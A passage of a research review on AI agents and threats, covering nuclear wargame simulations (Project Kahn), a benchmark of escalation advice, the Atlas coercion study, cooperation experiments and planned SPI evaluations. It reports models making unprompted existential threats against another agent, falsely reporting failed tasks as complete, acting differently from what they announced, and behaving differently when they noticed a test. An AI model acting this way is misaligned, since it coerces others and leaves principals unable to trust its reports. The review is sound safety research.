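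A more recent simulation, Project Kahn, touches on all four links. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

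### Signals and forecasts

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the announcement (within 50 points) | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further than announced | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short of the announcement | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Average error when forecasting the rival | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |
| Rival's action minus the forecast, on average | −6 | +43 | −55 |
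| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |

All three models sometimes announced one thing and did another. Claude did so mainly when the stakes were high. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when they scored below 200, but 70% of its actions scoring between 200 and 500 went further than it had announced. Its rivals had access to this record but did not adjust to it.

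The size of the forecast errors is hard to interpret because the scale is uneven. An error of 85 points covers most of the range from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, but is less than the gap between the two gravest nuclear threats. The direction of the errors is more informative. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint from its rivals, while Gemini tended to expect too little.

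The most serious misjudgements came near deadlines. GPT-5.2 usually held back in its four open-ended games against the other models, and it lost all of them. With a deadline, it won six out of eight games, and its average action rose from 78 to 200. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

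A rival that sees GPT-5.2 hold back for ten turns can't tell whether it dislikes escalation or is restrained only while it still has time to recover. Both explanations fit every turn before the last few, so a longer record of the same kind wouldn't help. Clifton's puzzle about the Responder that rejects low offers is similar.

The games show that models can badly misjudge a rival, but they don't show that mismatched priors were the cause. Both sides saw the same history of moves, and Payne's briefings described each side to the other. One side read that its opponent was erratic and had a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. A model's misjudgment could therefore have come from its briefing or from earlier turns, rather than from beliefs it brought to the game.

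### Threats that rivals ignored

Payne counted 285 conditional threats, of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The rival de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%. In the running game, a threat has to succeed about 29% of the time to be worth making, so a Threatener with a 27% success rate that carried out every failed threat would lose about 0.11 per threat. Counting all 77 as successes is generous, because rivals may have de-escalated for other reasons, and de-escalating only meant choosing a milder action. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one.

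GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to act on them, while Claude made 34 and followed through more reliably. Their rivals noted this difference in their assessments. Yet Claude's threats worked only 29% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2's. These results give little sign that a reputation for following through makes threats more effective, although 34 threats are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

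Shows of force didn't work much better. After a model took a nuclear-level action, such as an alert, a threat or a strike, its rival de-escalated 25% of the time. Rivals de-escalated even less often after an actual nuclear strike. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible, reached nuclear use by turn 4 and finished their game by turn 7. Payne concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict. In the running game, credibility makes Target give in, but that assumes Target would rather give in than fight.

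Of the three all-out nuclear attacks, Gemini chose one deliberately and the other two were accidents. Payne's program gave nuclear-level actions a 5% to 15% chance of escalating by one to three steps, and told only the side that had the accident. GPT-5.2 chose a "final nuclear warning" in one game and tactical strikes in another, and the program turned both into all-out war. The warning was a threat that GPT-5.2 had chosen not to carry out, but the program randomly carried it out anyway.

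The rules of the game explain some of these results. The side that takes the more aggressive action gains territory, and the side with enough territory wins, so a model may benefit from carrying out a threat. In the running game, Threatener only loses by doing so. The scenarios also discouraged concessions; in one, the prompt said that backing down would lead allies to defect. The gravest nuclear threats gained little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave the models a reason to use one. Each side saw the other's announcement only after both had moved, so an announcement couldn't influence the action it referred to.

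For these reasons, Project Kahn is better evidence about prediction than about carrying out threats. It shows that models will follow through when escalation benefits them, but not what they would do when they would only hurt themselves by punishing an opponent. Payne also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

### Advising a state to threaten

Jensen and colleagues tested only whether models recommend threats. Each model advises a state in a crisis but faces no live opponent. Their benchmark has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. By varying the country and the wording, they turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

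In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of GLM-4.7's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation most often, in 58% of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9%.

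The models weren't very consistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, though Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time, so their order may account for some of the disagreement. An agent that knew which model its rival was running might still know only the odds that the rival would make a threat. That is much closer to the gamble on resolve than to a deterministic setting. A developer could switch off the random sampling, but trivial changes in the prompt might still change the answer.

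Some changes had a more systematic effect. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the prompt added that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent, who found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. A principal could easily and unintentionally change how its agent handles threats by translating the agent's instructions.

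### Threatening a colleague

*Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues, Compassion in Machine Learning, 2026) tested whether one model would threaten another without being asked to. The tested model works in an office and needs a simple task done, such as tidying a data file. Only an agent called Atlas can do it, and Atlas politely refuses every time. The model can message Atlas again, report the task as complete or report it as failed. It labels each message with its level of pressure on a nine-step "coercion ladder", which runs from rephrasing the request to threatening Atlas's existence.

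The researchers tested Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Haiku 4.5 played Atlas in almost every set-up. Each model attempted ten tasks three times, with at most 12 turns per conversation.

The results depended heavily on who had built the model. In the basic set-up, the two Claude models generally went no further than rephrasing the task, and threatened Atlas's existence once in 60 conversations. The four models from other developers did so in 89 of 120.

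Other changes to the set-up also mattered:

- **Authority:** With the ladder hidden and another model judging the messages, the four non-Anthropic models made existential threats in 109 of 240 conversations as Atlas's peer, and in 166 of 240 as its manager.
- **A good excuse:** When Atlas had a real scheduling conflict, Grok and GPT-5.2 seemed to moderate their threats somewhat. Gemini and DeepSeek still threatened its existence every time.
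- **Instructions:** When the prompt told the models not to coerce Atlas, none of them made an existential threat.

The study tests only whether models make threats. Atlas always refuses, so threats can't succeed, and the models have no way to shut it down. In the scenario, Atlas will be decommissioned if it doesn't do the task. Commenting on the researchers' summary, Ozerov pointed out that a message about this could be a helpful warning rather than a threat. A member of the team replied that models also reached the top step when the scenario didn't mention decommissioning, though some did so a little less often.

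Ozerov suggested giving the models a tool that really deletes Atlas. That would show whether models carry out their threats, and whether some would delete Atlas without threatening it first. Researchers could also record whether a model tells the next Atlas what happened to the last one, which would be an attempt to build a reputation.

When the models in the study had no easy way to report failure, Grok and Gemini each falsely claimed in at least 20 of 30 conversations that the task was done. A principal whose agent behaves like this might not learn that the agent had made threats or that the threats had failed. Giving the models a simple way to report failure almost eliminated the false reports, but it didn't reduce the threats.

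### Models that can bind themselves

Commitment experiments with language models have mostly concerned cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if they all cooperate. In the unmodified, one-off games, the models consistently acted selfishly. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms: repeated play with the same partner, reputation with changing partners, a mediator that players can let decide for them, or a contract.

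A contract sets payments between the players that depend on what they do. In one of the games, a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the other player 2. A player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both cooperate.

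Contracts and mediators worked best. Cooperation through repeated play fell sharply when partners kept changing. This is some evidence that models use binding arrangements better than they use reputation, and the same may be true of threats. Most of the models' written explanations appealed at least partly to self-interest. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if the models that earned more became more common, and found that cooperation increased under the mechanisms, so competition needn't undermine cooperation if agents have a good way to bind themselves.

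A Threatener could in principle use a similar contract to promise a third party that it would pay a penalty for backing down, like the deposit described earlier. Tewolde and colleagues didn't offer the models that option. Their contracts also needed both players' consent, and a Target would have no reason to agree to a Threatener's contract. The experiment shows that models can use commitment devices for mutual benefit, but it didn't test whether they would use them for extortion.

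Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had models write programs that could read each other before acting, as in Tennenholtz's theory. The programs parsed the opponent's code and adapted their strategy to it. The researchers also simulated how a population of open-weight models would evolve if some started with cooperative aims, some with deceptive ones, and some just tried to maximise their payoffs. The population settled into approximate program equilibria. The work tests prediction and commitment together, and it suggests that Tennenholtz's idea also applies to agents that aren't ideal. But his theorem allows extortionate equilibria as well as cooperative ones, so models that can find an equilibrium won't necessarily find a good one.

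### Tests for hasty commitments

An agent can also do damage by committing itself before considering the alternatives. Suppose a company asks a model to write standing orders for its negotiating agent, and the model suggests punishing every refusal, with no exceptions. Those orders would rule out the renegotiation clause described earlier, which might have limited the damage if two such agents clashed.

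The Center on Long-Term Risk began testing for this kind of mistake in 2026. Its agenda calls behaviour "SPI-incompatible" if it could unwisely prevent agents from using safe Pareto improvements later. The planned tests look for several failures:

- The model makes or recommends such a commitment, including when a user asks for it.
- It doesn't suggest an SPI in a situation where one would clearly help.
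- It misunderstands what an SPI is, even with a definition in front of it.
- It rejects an SPI because of a clear error about the other side's incentives.
- It is too confident about questions on which experts disagree.
- It makes a high-stakes decision without looking into SPIs, although it has the time and the tools to do so.

The researchers plan to start with simple conversations, then test models that negotiate through other agents, and eventually use richer environments such as Project Kahn. The tests will check whether an agent keeps the option of a less harmful outcome before anyone makes a threat, a step that comes before the four links.

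This work is at a very early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a "brief report" on the group's first tests and says that a shortage of staff time is slowing its work on SPIs. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) is a guide to initial research, with a suggested workflow, next steps and a rough sense of what counts as clearly bad behaviour. Neither document gives a failure rate for any model, but DiGiovanni reports anecdotally that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of context.

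The group expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it isn't sure that results from current models will apply to later ones. It also worries that attempts to fix the failures could backfire, for example by making models too slow to accept commitments that would support SPIs. So developers can use the tests to look for specific failures, but not yet to judge how worried to be.

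### What models expect of each other

Clifton's model depends on what Threatener thinks Target believes. None of these experiments directly measures whether models from different developers hold different beliefs about one another. Payne's comes closest, because each model rated its rival's credibility and forecast its actions. Based on recent behaviour, rivals rated Claude "highly credible" 51% of the time, GPT-5.2 52% of the time and Gemini 21% of the time. But each model was rating a fictional leader whose moves it had been watching, so the ratings don't show what it would expect from another developer's agent before any interaction.

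Indirect evidence suggests that such beliefs could differ. If an agent predicts what others will do from what it would do itself, a Claude model that almost never threatens Atlas would expect few threats, while a DeepSeek model that usually does would expect many. Payne found some reasoning of this kind. GPT-5.2 blamed poor judgement for Claude's habit of going further than it had announced, which Payne thinks was a deliberate tactic.

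It is also unclear whether models treat similar agents differently. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate with each other. In the study by Compassion in Machine Learning, however, Grok and Gemini threatened Atlas just as much when it was a copy of themselves. Both results may hold, because cooperating with a similar partner can benefit a model in a game, whereas Atlas refused whether or not it was a copy.

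A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show the same threat to models from two developers, ask each for the probability that it is real, and ask each what it thinks the other will answer. The first answer corresponds to p_Ta and the second to p_Th. Researchers could then vary the demand and the harm to see how often the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of the concession threshold. They would also have to check that the models act on the probabilities they state, because they may not, which is the weakness Shah saw in solutions designed for ideal agents.

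### What role-play can show

In nearly all these experiments, a model is playing a part in a story that someone wrote to produce conflict. Payne's scenarios draw on the Cold War, and a model trained on decades of nuclear strategy may just be continuing a familiar kind of text. Payne replies that the same prompts led to very different play. In one game of a scenario that warned of an imminent attack, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear strike by turn 4. In another game of the same scenario, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions and went on to win. This is a good argument that the prompts alone didn't determine the results, but it doesn't show that either model would behave the same way if the weapons were real.

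Models may also notice that they are in a test. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the only model in the Atlas study whose full reasoning the researchers could read, recognised this in 10 of 30 conversations and tended to make existential threats in those. It might have threatened Atlas less if it had thought the situation was real. When Anthropic made its simulated tests more realistic, most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took less initiative, but this was probably because the changes had made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious. Anthropic still describes realism as an open challenge.

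The models' explanations also need careful reading. Payne had the models write out their reasoning before they acted, and found some signs that the reasoning influenced their choices. Claude, for example, explained why it would threaten a strategic nuclear attack but not launch one, and it kept to this in every game. But GPT-5.2 repeatedly described how its restraint was failing, then continued to show restraint.

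Test results can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic found that leading models took harmful actions in simulated scenarios that included blackmail, and has since reported substantial progress on those tests. Compassion in Machine Learning has added newer models, including Claude Fable 5, to its benchmark. When Ozerov asked whether the benchmark would still work on models trained on text about it, the researchers answered that they could easily write new scenarios.

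Role-play is most useful for showing what a model can do and which conditions change its behaviour. The Atlas study shows that several models will threaten another agent without being told to, and that one sentence in the prompt can stop them. It can't show how often models make such threats in ordinary work, because the researchers chose conditions to bring out coercion.

Deployed agents also differ in whom they meet. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. They report that some agents already deal with unknown parties on the open internet. The office in the Atlas study is of the first kind, so one employer could forbid coercion by every agent. On the open internet, a principal can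 forbid it only for its own agent, and a rival can just as easily tell its agent to make threats.
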